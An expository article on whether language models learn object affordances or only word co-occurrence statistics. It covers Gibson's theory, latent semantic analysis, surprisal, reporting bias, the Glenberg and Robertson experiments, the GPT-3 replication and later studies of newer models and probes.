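# Do language models learn object affordances or only word co-occurrences?

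## What affordances are and what word statistics can record

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular agent, such as a person or an animal. The term comes from the psychology of perception. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting words in very large collections of text, and they can write fluently about everyday objects. Researchers disagree about whether the models have learned what people can do with those objects or only which words tend to appear near one another.

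A man called Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and needs something to dry his feet. He could use a towel or his shirt, though shirts aren't made for that, but not his glasses. Most readers see this at once, even though they have never read a sentence about somebody drying his feet with a shirt. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) takes this example from an experiment that Glenberg and Robertson published in 2000.

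### Affordance, function and physical property

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 book chapter, the psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford" to mean what the environment "offers the animal", for good or ill. His basic example is the ground. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A pond's surface meets these conditions for a water bug but not for a person. A person can sit on a supporting surface if it is also about knee-high, a height that is lower for a child than for an adult. Jones and colleagues make the same point with a chair, which affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant.

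An affordance depends on an object's physical properties but is not itself one of them. Cotton soaks up water and bends round a foot, while lenses and wire frames do neither, and anyone can measure those properties without considering an animal. Whether the object affords drying also depends on whose feet need drying. A doll's towel is as absorbent per square inch as a bath towel, but it is too small to be much use for drying Erik's feet. In a similar example from Gibson, a person can pick up a five-inch cube with one hand but not a ten-inch cube, which is wider than the hand can span.

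An object's function is what it is for, by design or custom, which is different from what it affords. A towel's function is to dry things and a shirt's is to clothe someone, but both afford drying. Most objects afford many actions unrelated to their function, and natural objects may have no function at all. Gibson lists several uses for a stone, including as a missile, paperweight, bookend, hammer or pendulum bob. However, he did not keep the two ideas strictly apart. He says a postbox affords posting a letter, provided that the person writes letters and lives somewhere with a postal service. That affordance exists only because of a custom, and examining the metal box would not reveal it. The shirt is a clearer example of the difference between affordance and function, since its capacity to dry feet does not depend on convention.

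Gibson also held that an affordance does not change with anyone's needs. The shirt affords drying even when Erik's feet are dry, and it would do so if nobody ever noticed. A model can therefore be right or wrong about what the shirt affords, whatever people have written about shirts. More controversially, Gibson held that animals perceive affordances directly, from information in the light that reaches their eyes, without first having to classify or name the object. A model trained only on text learns the names of objects without receiving any of this light.

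### From word counts to vectors

The idea that such a model could learn meanings rests on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, so a learner can infer meanings from contexts. The linguist Zellig Harris illustrated it in 1954 with "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". People use "oculist" and "eye-doctor" in almost all the same contexts, but "lawyer" in only some of them. The hypothesis is usually quoted with a slogan from the British linguist J.R. Firth, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022) point out in *What company do words keep?* that Firth had a broader notion of company than the people who now quote him. His "context of situation" included non-verbal actors and objects, so he would have counted the lake and the wet feet as context along with the neighbouring words.

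Latent semantic analysis, a method from around 1990, shows how much the narrower, text-only version can achieve. Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998), in *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis*, explain it with the titles of nine technical memos, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory. They build a table that records how often each of twelve words occurs in each title. (With a real body of text, the method also reweights these counts so that words spread evenly over all contexts matter less.) Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, then gives each word coordinates along a new set of axes, ordered by how much of the table's pattern each one captures. Finally, the method discards most of the axes, keeping two in this example and often several hundred in real applications.

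Each word is now a short list of numbers, a vector, and the usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves a score that depends only on their directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

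In the nine titles, "human" and "user" never occur together, and the cosine between their original rows is exactly 0. After the compression to two axes, it is about 0.89. "Human" and "minors" (a term from graph theory) never occur together either, but their cosine goes from 0 to about −0.27. The difference comes from indirect links. "Human" and "user" both occur with "interface", "computer" and "system", and with only two axes the method has to give them similar coordinates. Landauer and Dumais, who in 1997 proposed the method as a theory of how people acquire knowledge, gave the natural example of "gears" and "brakes", which writers may seldom mention together but which both occur with "cars".

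Even a method as simple as latent semantic analysis does more than count which words appear side by side. It could in principle bring "shirt" closer to "towel" through words like "cotton" or "laundry", even if no sentence described someone drying himself with a shirt. But it ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish drying one's feet with a shirt from drying a shirt with one's feet. The cosine between two words also measures how related they are without indicating the relation. Lakes are probably more closely related to wet feet than shirts are, but a lake cannot be used to dry them.

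### Predicting words in context

A modern language model learns from the same raw material in a different way. It is a neural network with many layers, trained to predict a missing or upcoming token (a word or part of a word) from the text around it. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, rather than a table of counts, so that the token that actually occurred would have received a higher probability.

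As a result, a word no longer has a single fixed vector. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, give the example of "ape", which has one representation in a sentence about an ape eating a banana and another in a sentence about a fighter who "went ape mode". Word order also affects the representation. This removes an obstacle to capturing affordances, because "shirt" can have one representation when Erik irons a shirt and another when he rubs it over his feet, with each emphasizing different features of shirts.

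Prediction also provides a measure that researchers can read off directly. The surprisal of a word is

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | context)

where p is the probability the model gives the word in that context. Suppose that after "Erik needed something to get dry. He used his" a model gives "towel" a probability of 1/4, "shirt" 1/64 and "glasses" 1/1,024. (These figures are invented for the arithmetic.) The surprisals are 2, 6 and 10 bits. Each extra bit means that the model finds the word half as likely, so the gap of 4 bits between "shirt" and "glasses" means that it expects "shirt" sixteen times as strongly. If a word consists of several tokens, their surprisals add up.

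A gap like that is evidence that the model treats the two objects differently. But "glasses" might score worse merely because it is the rarer word, which is why Jones and colleagues control for word frequency in their analysis. The gap also doesn't show why the model expects one word more than another. It would be the same whether the model had learned something about absorbent cloth or had seen a few stories in which somebody dried off with a shirt.

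### What text leaves out

Learning from text alone is also difficult because people do not write about things in proportion to how common they are. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme named this tendency reporting bias and measured it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "exhaled" 168,985 times. The text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

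They trace the bias to two habits of good communicators, who leave out what the listener already knows or can infer and prefer to talk about what is interesting. For example, people don't mention that a man has two legs. Some knowledge, such as the fact that you can't grab something out of reach, is hardly ever stated because children learn it by handling things before they can talk.

Word counts are a poor record of affordances because people rarely write down what is obvious. That a shirt soaks up water is too obvious to mention, and that glasses don't is, if anything, more obvious still. A count of sentences about drying feet with either object will be near zero, for glasses because it can't be done and for a shirt because people seldom do it and have little reason to write about it when they do. A learner that treated the absence of such sentences as evidence of impossibility would wrongly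 conclude that a shirt can't dry feet.

Gordon and Van Durme point out, however, that text reveals some unstated knowledge through what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses often break. Similarly, a complaint that a shirt was still soaked an hour after the rain contains information about cloth and water, and there is a lot of text like this.

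Early results were mixed on how well models recover what text under-reports. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that the models of the time estimated common but unspoken events better than raw text frequencies would suggest, but overestimated very rare ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects. Colour is a good test of the bias because "green banana" is far more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. For 198 objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. RoBERTa, a fairly small model, scored 42.9%, no better than the counts. The largest version of GPT-3, a much bigger model from 2020, scored 82.3% when given five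 worked examples.

So reporting bias is a real distortion, but a large enough model can mostly correct it, at least for colour. Liu and colleagues say the larger models may have abstracted something about bananas, or may just be better at remembering longer passages that state the colour. Colour is also easier to learn from text than an object's uses are. A banana's colour doesn't depend on who is looking, and a few sentences are enough to establish it, whereas a shirt's usefulness depends on the task and on the body of the person doing it.

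### Three meanings of "learning an affordance"

Even a model that corrected every bias in its text would face an older objection, that its words are connected only to other words and not to things. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding means a link between words and perception, action or the objects that the words refer to. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen illustrate it with somebody who knows "cat" only through its nearest neighbours in a vector space. This person could go from "cat" to "cats" to "felines" and back to "cats" without ever being able to pick out a cat. They separate this from the embodiment objection, which is that people understand words partly by re-running bodily experience. One could accept this and still wonder whether it is the only way to understand words. Landauer and colleagues conceded that none of their method's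 knowledge came directly from perception, but they noted that the people who wrote the text had bodies, and that some of what those people saw and felt survives in their choice of words.

"Learning an affordance" can mean at least three things, so the grounding objection refutes some claims about affordances but is irrelevant to others.

- **Recall of known uses.** The model has stored a link between an object's name and what people usually do with it. This is enough for the towel.
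- **Inference from properties.** The model works out a use from material, shape, size and other physical facts, together with the demands of the task. The shirt calls for this, unless its use for drying happens to be in the training text. So does an example from Jones and colleagues, pressing the wrinkles out of a skirt with a warm thermos flask.
- **Perceptual or bodily knowledge.** The learner knows what wet cloth feels like, or could see from across a room that a particular shirt is big enough and dry enough to be worth using.

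Knowing what an object is for, having handled it, and inferring what it could do don't always occur together. A person who has never ironed anything may know what an iron is for, and someone who has handled hot flasks all her life may never have thought of using one to press clothes. An engineer can infer from a data sheet that an unfamiliar fabric will absorb water, without touching it.

Confusion between these meanings explains some of the disagreement. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises a workshop where one participant asked whether there was anything to test, since it seemed to follow that language models do not learn affordances if they learn only distributional information. Another objected that researchers were still debating whether such systems understand anything beyond distributional information. If learning an affordance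 means having bodily knowledge, the first participant's conclusion follows for a model trained only on text, and no experiment could overturn it. But if it means inferring an object's uses from its properties, researchers have to test whether models can do this.

The main positions differ partly in which of these abilities they say models lack. Glenberg suspects that people grasp many affordances by simulating the action with the brain's systems for sensing and moving. If he is right, a model without bodily knowledge will be poor at inference. Those who think that text carries enough information disagree. They can accept that no language model has ever felt a wet sock and still expect it to choose the shirt. A narrower criticism, which doesn't concern bodies, is that models have an enormous store of known uses but don't reliably find new ones. Such a model would get the towel right every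 time but do little better than guess between the shirt and the glasses.

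## The view that word statistics miss affordances

The example of the shirt and the glasses first appeared in a critique of latent semantic analysis. Landauer and Dumais, who proposed the method, had suggested that people could infer most of what words refer to from experience of words alone. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) replied that readers understand a sentence by simulating whether its objects and actions fit together, and that text lacks the information this simulation uses.

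### Understanding by simulation

They call their account the Indexical Hypothesis. Take the sentence "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb". The reader connects each phrase to a thing, so "the chair" may be connected to a real chair in the room or to a mental stand-in that preserves something of how chairs look and feel. The reader uses that thing, not the word, to work out what the chair affords somebody like Jareb. The reader then combines the affordances with the action, using the grammar to put Jareb on the chair and not under it. The sentence makes sense if Jareb could do what results, so it wouldn't make sense if Jareb were a pet fish.

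On this account, biology and physics decide which combinations work. A person can sit and eat but can't sit and jump, and nobody needs a rule about the words "sit" and "jump" to see why. Likewise, Erik can't dry his feet with his glasses. But suppose, as Glenberg and Robertson do, that he had been clowning around in a large pair of glasses carved out of sponge. Then he could. The word "glasses" has the same statistics as before, but the object affords something new. (The example counts for less against a modern language model, whose representation of "glasses" can change when "sponge" appears nearby.)

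Their boldest claim is that no system of ungrounded symbols could do what readers do, however much text it had. The word "newspaper" isn't itself wide or flexible, so a system that has only words needs another way to work out that a newspaper will shield a face from the wind and a matchbook won't. Chaining stored facts together could give the wrong answer, because with enough facts almost anything can be linked to anything. For example, matchbooks are cardboard, recyclers turn cardboard into newsprint, and newsprint covers a face, so a matchbook should shield a face too. Weighing how well the facts agree could also fail, because facts that hold in general can mislead in a new situation. Snapping a pencil ruins the pencil and stabbing a tennis ball ruins the ball, yet half a pencil stuck through a tennis ball makes a passable spinner for a board game. A system might also store enough detail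 about shape to generate a picture of the newspaper against the face and check the fit, but they reply that it would then be relying on the picture rather than the symbols.

This argument isn't a proof, because the two psychologists found faults only in the procedures they considered, and other procedures might have none. A network that has learned from billions of examples which facts matter in which contexts might avoid both the runaway chain and the ruined pencil, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

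Their own account is also less exact than a word-vector method. They admit that nearly every step needs further specification, including how people derive and combine affordances. Curt Burgess, who helped create HAL, another word-vector method they attack, made a similar complaint about embodied theories. In *High-Dimensional Memory Models*, he calls methods like his a first approximation to an embodied model, and a better place to start than opaque models with unspecified processes.

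### The experiments of 2000

Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios, each with three endings. In one, Mike is freezing as he walks into a brisk wind and has to cover his face, so he buys a ski mask (the related version), a newspaper (the afforded version) or a matchbook (the nonafforded version). In another, Marissa forgot to bring her pillow on a camping trip, so she stuffs an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water.

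They designed the afforded and nonafforded endings so that latent semantic analysis could not tell them apart. To check this, they used vectors with up to 419 dimensions from the method's website. The cosine between the final sentence and the opening of the scenario averaged 0.42 for afforded endings and 0.43 for nonafforded and related endings. This is a weak check, because the method represents a sentence by the average of its words, so sentences that differ in only one or two words will have similar scores. So they also compared the object with the key word for its use, such as "newspaper" with "face". This cosine averaged 0.06 for both afforded and nonafforded endings, and 0.25 for related ones.

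Twenty-four students rated every ending from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Among those who made this rating first, the averages were 6.10 for related endings, 4.32 for afforded ones and 1.31 for nonafforded ones. The afforded and nonafforded endings had equal cosines despite the wide gap in their ratings, and neither cosine predicted sensibility. The students also rated how easily they could imagine each scene, and within each kind of ending the two ratings correlated at 0.90 or higher. The authors take these high correlations as a sign of simulation, but the same students gave both ratings, and someone who has just called a sentence nonsense is unlikely to say that it is easy to picture.

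A matchbook may simply be an odd thing to mention, so a second experiment, with 17 new scenarios and 40 students, used each object in both an afforded and a nonafforded sentence. In one scenario, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. She can reach up with a broom to get gum off a ceiling tile, but getting down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off a ceiling tile makes little sense. For a floor tile, the reverse is true. Students who rated sensibility first gave afforded sentences an average of 5.34 and nonafforded ones 2.25, though the cosines were again almost identical.

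A third experiment used nouns as verbs. In one story, Lori's new table slopes and she notices a pile of hardcover books. The sentence that follows is "She booked the leg", meaning that she put a book under the short leg. After stories like this one, 96% of the students' paraphrases gave the intended meaning. The students rated the same sentences much less sensible after stories that shared many of the same words but in which the object was not useful. The cosines did not predict this difference.

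One objection is that the students were recalling facts rather than simulating anything, since some people do know that leaves can fill a pillow. Glenberg and Robertson answer that they chose uses they had rarely or never come across, and that the near-zero cosines show the words seldom share a context. They also report that people read afforded sentences as quickly as related ones, which would be surprising if readers had to stop and puzzle out the afforded ones.

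Since the experiments used endings chosen to have equal cosines, they can't show how often latent semantic analysis goes wrong on ordinary sentences. They do show that people use something these cosines leave out, but bodily knowledge may be only a small part of it. In an encyclopedia-based version of the method, a sentence about classical conditioning has a slightly higher cosine with one about "pairing two types of Pavlov" (0.38) than with the same sentence using "stimuli" instead of "Pavlov" (0.36). People don't need bodily knowledge to see that this is wrong. The paper presents the example as further evidence against the method, but it also suggests that the cosines mostly track topic, and that a better text-only method might improve on them without a body.

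### The replication of 2022

Jones and colleagues pointed out that a single distributional model that captures affordances would refute the claim that distributional models in general can't capture them. They therefore ran the 18 scenarios from the first experiment on three neural language models.

BERT and RoBERTa, with about 340 million parameters each (the internal numbers that training adjusts), predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and far more training text, predicts a word only from the text before it. In "He used his shirt to dry his feet", that text doesn't include the shirt's purpose, although the opening has already mentioned that Erik needs to get dry. Jones and colleagues therefore measured GPT-3's surprisal both for the object alone and as an average over the object and the words after it. They also used RoBERTa's surprisal,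 BERT's surprisal and two BERT cosines like those used in 2000, for a total of six measures.

For each measure, the researchers tested how much the label "afforded" or "nonafforded" improved a statistical model that already included the frequency of the object's name. χ² measures the improvement, and p is the probability of an improvement at least that large if the label made no difference. The label significantly improved the statistical model only for GPT-3, whose surprisal was higher for nonafforded objects, both for the object alone (χ² = 9.125, p = 0.003) and with the following words (χ² = 6.617, p = 0.010).

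RoBERTa's surprisal and one of the BERT cosines distinguished related objects from afforded ones, such as the towel from the shirt, as latent semantic analysis had. GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern: it separated the shirt from the glasses but showed no statistically reliable difference between the towel and the shirt. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may be using deeper cues in the context than the relatedness of two words.

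They also repeated the human part of the experiment, keeping data from 123 of 142 students. In 2000 each student had rated all three endings of every scenario, but now each saw only one, so nobody could compare the shirt with the glasses. They also stopped asking students to rate how easy the scene was to imagine, because the request itself might prompt them to simulate it. The students still found afforded uses far more sensible than nonafforded ones (χ² = 45.7, p < 0.001), and related uses more sensible than afforded ones (χ² = 10.6, p = 0.001).

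Finally, they tested whether the models' measures could account for the gap between afforded and nonafforded uses in the students' ratings. They added each measure to a basic statistical model of the ratings, then added the afforded/nonafforded label. In the table, improvements of 4.74 or more are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Improvement from the measure (χ²) | Further improvement from the label (χ²) |
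|---|---|---|
| BERT cosine, opening to final sentence | 0.946 | 45.3 |
| BERT cosine, object to use | 0.00 | 45.7 |
| BERT surprisal | 4.74 | 44.5 |
| RoBERTa surprisal | 1.77 | 45.9 |
| GPT-3 surprisal, object | 11.1 | 36.8 |
| GPT-3 surprisal, object and later words | 7.48 | 39.4 |

The last column drops only to 36.8. It would drop to around zero if GPT-3's surprisal captured everything about affordances that influences people, because the label would then add nothing. GPT-3's best measure explained 0.13 of the variance in the ratings, while the label alone explained 0.34.

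### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Jones and colleagues found that a model trained only on text, GPT-3, can be sensitive to the difference between afforded and nonafforded uses, and they accept that this undermines the original argument from latent semantic analysis. But none of the six measures could explain how affordances affect human readers, which is what they mean in their title by saying that distributional semantics "still can't account for affordances".

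Jones and colleagues leave open what would close the gap. GPT-3 was by far the largest of the three models and the only one to show the effect, so more data and parameters might be enough. Or there may be a limit to what text can provide. Even then, GPT-3 lacked more than a body, and Jones and colleagues also mention innate concepts, deliberate reasoning and an internal workspace for intermediate results. They note that Johns and Jones had reproduced the human ordering of the same scenarios in 2012 by adding people's ratings of perceptual features to word vectors, which suggests that the missing information could be perceptual without requiring the model to act.

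The comparison between 0.13 and 0.34 also sets a demanding standard. The label comes from the people who wrote the scenarios and contains no noise. Surprisal reflects what an object can do, but also everything else that affects how likely a word is, including reporting bias. A model with perfect information about cotton could still give "shirt" a low probability, and the label would then still add information. The tasks also differed, since the students judged whether a sentence made sense, while GPT-3 only assigned probabilities to its words.

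Surprisal can still be a good measure despite this. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) argues that word probabilities are a good guide to what models have learned about plausible events, both before and after instruction tuning. But a measure that is reliable across many sentences can still miss some of what a model could use to answer a question.

Separate evidence suggests that people use their motor systems to understand language about actions. *Influence of Object Affordance on Action Language Understanding* (2025) reports that affordances help people understand such language by strengthening the influence of a premotor area, which helps plan movements, on a parietal one. The study inferred this from brain recordings, which can't by themselves show that understanding depends on those areas. Interventions are better evidence. At the 2022 workshop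 that Millhouse and colleagues summarise, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto cited experiments in which disrupting motor regions, for instance with magnetic pulses, impaired people's understanding of relevant words.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out at the same workshop that people under muscle-blocking drugs can't move but remain conscious and can think normally. So the embodied view has to be about the brain's systems for movement, or about past experience handling things, rather than about having a working body at the time. Even firm evidence that people simulate drying feet wouldn't show that simulation is the only way to get the answer. Jones and colleagues suggest experiments that could test the role of simulation in people directly, such as limiting their experience with certain objects or keeping the relevant brain systems busy while they read.

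### Eighteen old scenarios

All of this evidence comes from very few sentences. Jones and colleagues concede that BERT's surprisal might have shown an effect with more than 18 scenarios, although GPT-3's result shows that 18 were enough to detect a fairly strong one. They also report averages, not how many scenarios each model got right, so it is unclear how consistent GPT-3 was from one scenario to the next, as Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. In *It takes a body to understand the world*, a 2023 article in The Conversation, Glenberg and Cameron Jones describe three complete failures. GPT-3 favoured a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work.

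Glenberg and Robertson also put all their materials, including the scenarios, online in 2000, long before anyone collected the text that trained GPT-3. Millhouse and colleagues report that people at the workshop worried that the scenarios were in the model's training data. Jones replied that there was no way to know, but that models had done worse on some other tests once researchers removed the test examples from the training data.

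Prior exposure to the test materials could explain why GPT-3 separated the shirt from the glasses, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-3 fell short of people. It may not explain much of the success either. The published materials contain every ending, so a model that had only memorised them would have seen "glasses" in Erik's story as often as "shirt". Exposure would help only if the model had also learned from the surrounding discussion of which ending makes sense. That is a greater risk when researchers ask a chatbot directly which object would work better, because the paper contains an answer to that question.

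### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all 18 scenarios on a model from 2024 or later. In June 2025, Michaelov and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that tested whether models rate possible but unusual events above impossible ones. One was the 2022 replication, which two of them had worked on.

The closest thing to a rerun is a small, older test that Glenberg and Jones described in The Conversation. They gave GPT-4 the three questions that GPT-3 had failed, and it answered all of them correctly. They couldn't repeat the full analysis because GPT-4 didn't output word probabilities. They say the improvement might come from earlier exposure to the questions, the model's larger size or its training on images. They also found a new question that GPT-4 got wrong. It chose a cup with the bottom cut off over a light bulb with the bottom cut off as the better container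 for water, although the cup would be open at both ends and the bulb, turned over, would form a small bowl.

In the same article, they argue that a model without a body can only "fake" an affordance by drawing on something similar in its training text. In this form, the view is hard to test, because a sceptic can call any correct answer a fake. New trick questions are a fairer test, but one failure by GPT-4 in 2023 is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

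A rerun of another psychology experiment found a similar change from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave the models stories about a mop, a pencil and a whistle that Chaigneau and colleagues had given to people in 2004. In the mop story, Jane makes a tool for wiping up a spill by fixing a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick, and John later uses it. Other versions change one thing, such as replacing the cloth with plastic bags. People think that changing the tool's structure affects whether it will work more than changing Jane's reason for making it does. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92. GPT-3 did best when it could answer yes or no, with a correlation of 0.81, but even then it matched the predicted pattern in only four of six comparisons. The stories cover only three objects, and GPT-4 might also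 have seen them before, since they date from 2004. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to call its success humanlike processing.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) avoided that problem in *Shades of Zero* by writing 70 new sets of phrases, such as baking a cake inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable) or a freezer (impossible). They tested five neural models, ranging from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Llama 3 with 70 billion. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible, even after they controlled for how common each phrase was. A baseline that counts word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the three groups. The neural models had therefore learned more than how often those exact words follow one another.

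This is good evidence against the simplest version of the view that models only record co-occurrence. It is weaker evidence about affordances, because Hu and colleagues did not match the objects for relatedness as the 2000 experiment did. An air fryer is more closely related to baking than a freezer is, and that alone could explain some of the difference. The categories are also not entirely clear-cut, since people labelled the phrases meant to be impossible "impossible" only 63% of the time.

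Michaelov and colleagues show how much a word's relatedness to its context can affect the probability a model gives a sentence. They compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", which is impossible but on topic. On pairs like this, every model they tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did no better than chance, and many did worse. Larger models had no advantage. In a family of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, performance never rose above chance during training.

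Their impossible sentences all give a lifeless thing a role that only a living one can fill, so they don't test whether models can work out what cloth or glass is good for. The researchers also tested only base models, which developers have not yet tuned to answer questions, and looked only at probabilities. But the result exposes a gap in the original scenarios. Glenberg and Robertson made the afforded and nonafforded objects equally unrelated to the story, so relatedness could neither help nor mislead a model. GPT-3 never had to choose between a shirt and an object that belonged in the scene but wouldn't work. An ending in which Erik dries his feet with the lake would have been a harder test than the one in which he uses his glasses.

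## The view that text carries enough to learn affordances

A model that learned from text only which things are related would have no reason to prefer Erik's shirt to the lake. Those who think text is enough argue that good prediction requires learning more than this. Training rewards a language model for giving a high probability to the word that comes next, and that word often depends on what things are made of. A story that begins "The towels were all dirty, so she dried the baby with" is far more likely to continue with "a T-shirt" than with "a saucepan". A model with some record of which things absorb water would better predict this sentence and thousands of others about spills, rain and laundry.

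With 1,854 objects and 2,541 verbs, there are about 4.7 million possible pairs, and many sensible ones will never occur even in a huge body of text. Supporters also argue that storing a few dozen properties for each object, along with the properties each verb calls for, takes much less room than storing every pair and gives predictions for pairs that never occurred. On this view, training a model to predict words will produce something like the property "absorbent" for cloth, without anyone having to supply it.

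This suggests that properties would be useful to a model, but it doesn't prove that a model learns them in training. A simpler shortcut may predict ordinary text nearly as well. Topic seems to be one such shortcut, since models often preferred a parking ticket from a brake to one from an explorer.

### A count table with a missing entry

Jones and colleagues explain what it would take for a model to infer that a warm thermos flask can press the wrinkles out of a skirt. The training text is unlikely to mention this use, so "thermos" would have to occur in contexts similar to those of a word that does appear with pressing, such as "iron". The invented counts below show how this could work in a small body of text. Each number is how often the object occurs with the word or activity at the top of the column.

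| | Pressing a skirt | Warm | Smooth | Heavy | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Thermos | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hairpin | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Blanket | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first column, the thermos and the hairpin both have 0, so direct counts don't favor either. The cosine compares whole rows instead. For the iron and the thermos, the products of the entries add up to 0 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 8. The rows have lengths 5 and 3, so the cosine is 8/15, or about 0.53. For the iron and the hairpin, it is only 6/25, or 0.24. A method could fill each empty cell in the first column with the iron's count multiplied by the object's similarity to the iron. The thermos would then get about 2.1 for pressing a skirt and the hairpin about 1.0. This ranking is correct, even though no sentence in the text describes somebody pressing a skirt with a thermos.

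Unfortunately, the blanket scores even higher. Its cosine with the iron is 9/15, or 0.60, which gives it a score of 2.4 for pressing a skirt. This is partly because the table records words rather than properties. A "warm" blanket is usually one that keeps a sleeper warm, not one that is hot to the touch. Pressing also requires a firm surface, and the table has no column for firmness.

Adding that column would not be enough, because the cosine doesn't depend on the task. The thermos and the iron have a similarity of 0.53 whether somebody wants to press a skirt, which takes heat, or hold a door open, which takes only weight. A neural network could do better by making "heavy" count more when the text mentions a door, and it could learn to do so from sentences about bricks and dictionaries used as doorstops. Whether networks do this has to be tested.

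The claim that a model has learned "only co-occurrence" therefore has two meanings. It could mean that the model has only direct counts like those in the first column, which is false even of latent semantic analysis. It could also mean that everything in the model came from patterns of words, but that is true of every model trained only on text, including one that has learned which objects are firm and which are hot. Sceptics could more usefully argue that a model's similarities don't reliably pick out the property that the task requires.

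### A real table of objects and verbs

Lam, Pereira and colleagues, in *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact with them*, built a table of this kind for the 1,854 objects and 2,541 verbs mentioned above. In about three billion words of British web pages and Wikipedia, they counted how often each verb took each noun as its object. "She peeled the orange" counts, but a sentence that merely contains both "peel" and "orange" doesn't. Because some verbs, such as "see", go with almost everything, they replaced each count with a score for how much more often the pair occurs than chance would predict:

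score(noun, verb) = max(log [p(noun, verb) / (p(noun) × p(verb))], 0)

They then compressed the table to 70 dimensions with a method similar to latent semantic analysis. Unlike that method, theirs uses no negative numbers, which makes each dimension easier to read as a group of verbs. The top verbs in one dimension are "blanch", "boil", "steam", "drain" and "cook", and in another they are "wear", "don" and "unbutton". Other dimensions make little sense, such as the one that begins with "dodder" and "skedaddle".

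To test whether these dimensions captured affordances, Lam and colleagues ranked the verbs for each object and checked how high people's answers to "What can you do with this object?" ranked. A random ranking would score about 0.5, and a score near 1 means people's answers are close to the top. The uncompressed table scored 0.77 and the compressed one 0.88. On a second dataset, with many more actions per object, compression raised the score from 0.61 to 0.77. As with the thermos, indirect links recovered uses that the pair scores had missed, although most of the uses in these datasets are probably ordinary.

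They also tested whether the 70 dimensions could predict how people think about objects. Other researchers had collected about 1.5 million judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out, and had derived 49 dimensions from them. For each of these 49, Lam and colleagues correlated objects' actual values with the values predicted from their verbs. The correlation was 0.84 for being an animal, 0.82 for food and 0.61 for tools, but only 0.18 for redness.

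Lam and colleagues conclude that verbs predict an object's category and purpose well but its appearance poorly. Verbs were also poor predictors of the physical properties behind unusual uses. The correlation was 0.38 for being elongated, which helps in reaching a high shelf, and 0.22 for being permeable, which is probably the closest of the reported dimensions to soaking up water. The verbs used with "shirt" show clearly that it is something to wear, but they give much less information about whether it can soak up water. Lam and colleagues suggest adding adjectives, which might fill some of this gap.

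Another way to fill it is to ask people what objects are like. In 2012, Johns and Jones reproduced the human ordering of Glenberg and Robertson's scenarios using perceptual norms, which are collections of the features people report for objects. They measured the similarity between the verb and the object in each sentence.

Even if latent semantic analysis lacked perceptual information, as Jones and colleagues suggest, text may still contain it. Perceptual norms are reports by people who had a reason to state the obvious, because a researcher had asked them to. The norms may have helped by correcting reporting bias, in which case a much larger body of ordinary text might contain the same information in scattered form. The result also doesn't show that people reach their judgements this way. As Jones and colleagues point out, word statistics could be enough for a task even if people don't use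 them for it.

### What a probe can show

The numbers inside a modern language model have no labels such as "absorbent", so researchers have to look for a property in them. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train separately on the model's internal activity. Suppose that at some layer the model represents the word it has just read as a list of numbers **h**. A linear probe computes

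score = **w** · **h** + b

where **w** is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers adjust these until the score is high for words like "towel" and "sponge" and low for words like "spoon" and "window". If the probe then gives a high score to "shirt", which wasn't among its examples, **h** contains information that helps to separate absorbent things from others.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with a neuroscience method that uses brain scans to infer what information a person's brain represents. Each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can read every number in an open model.

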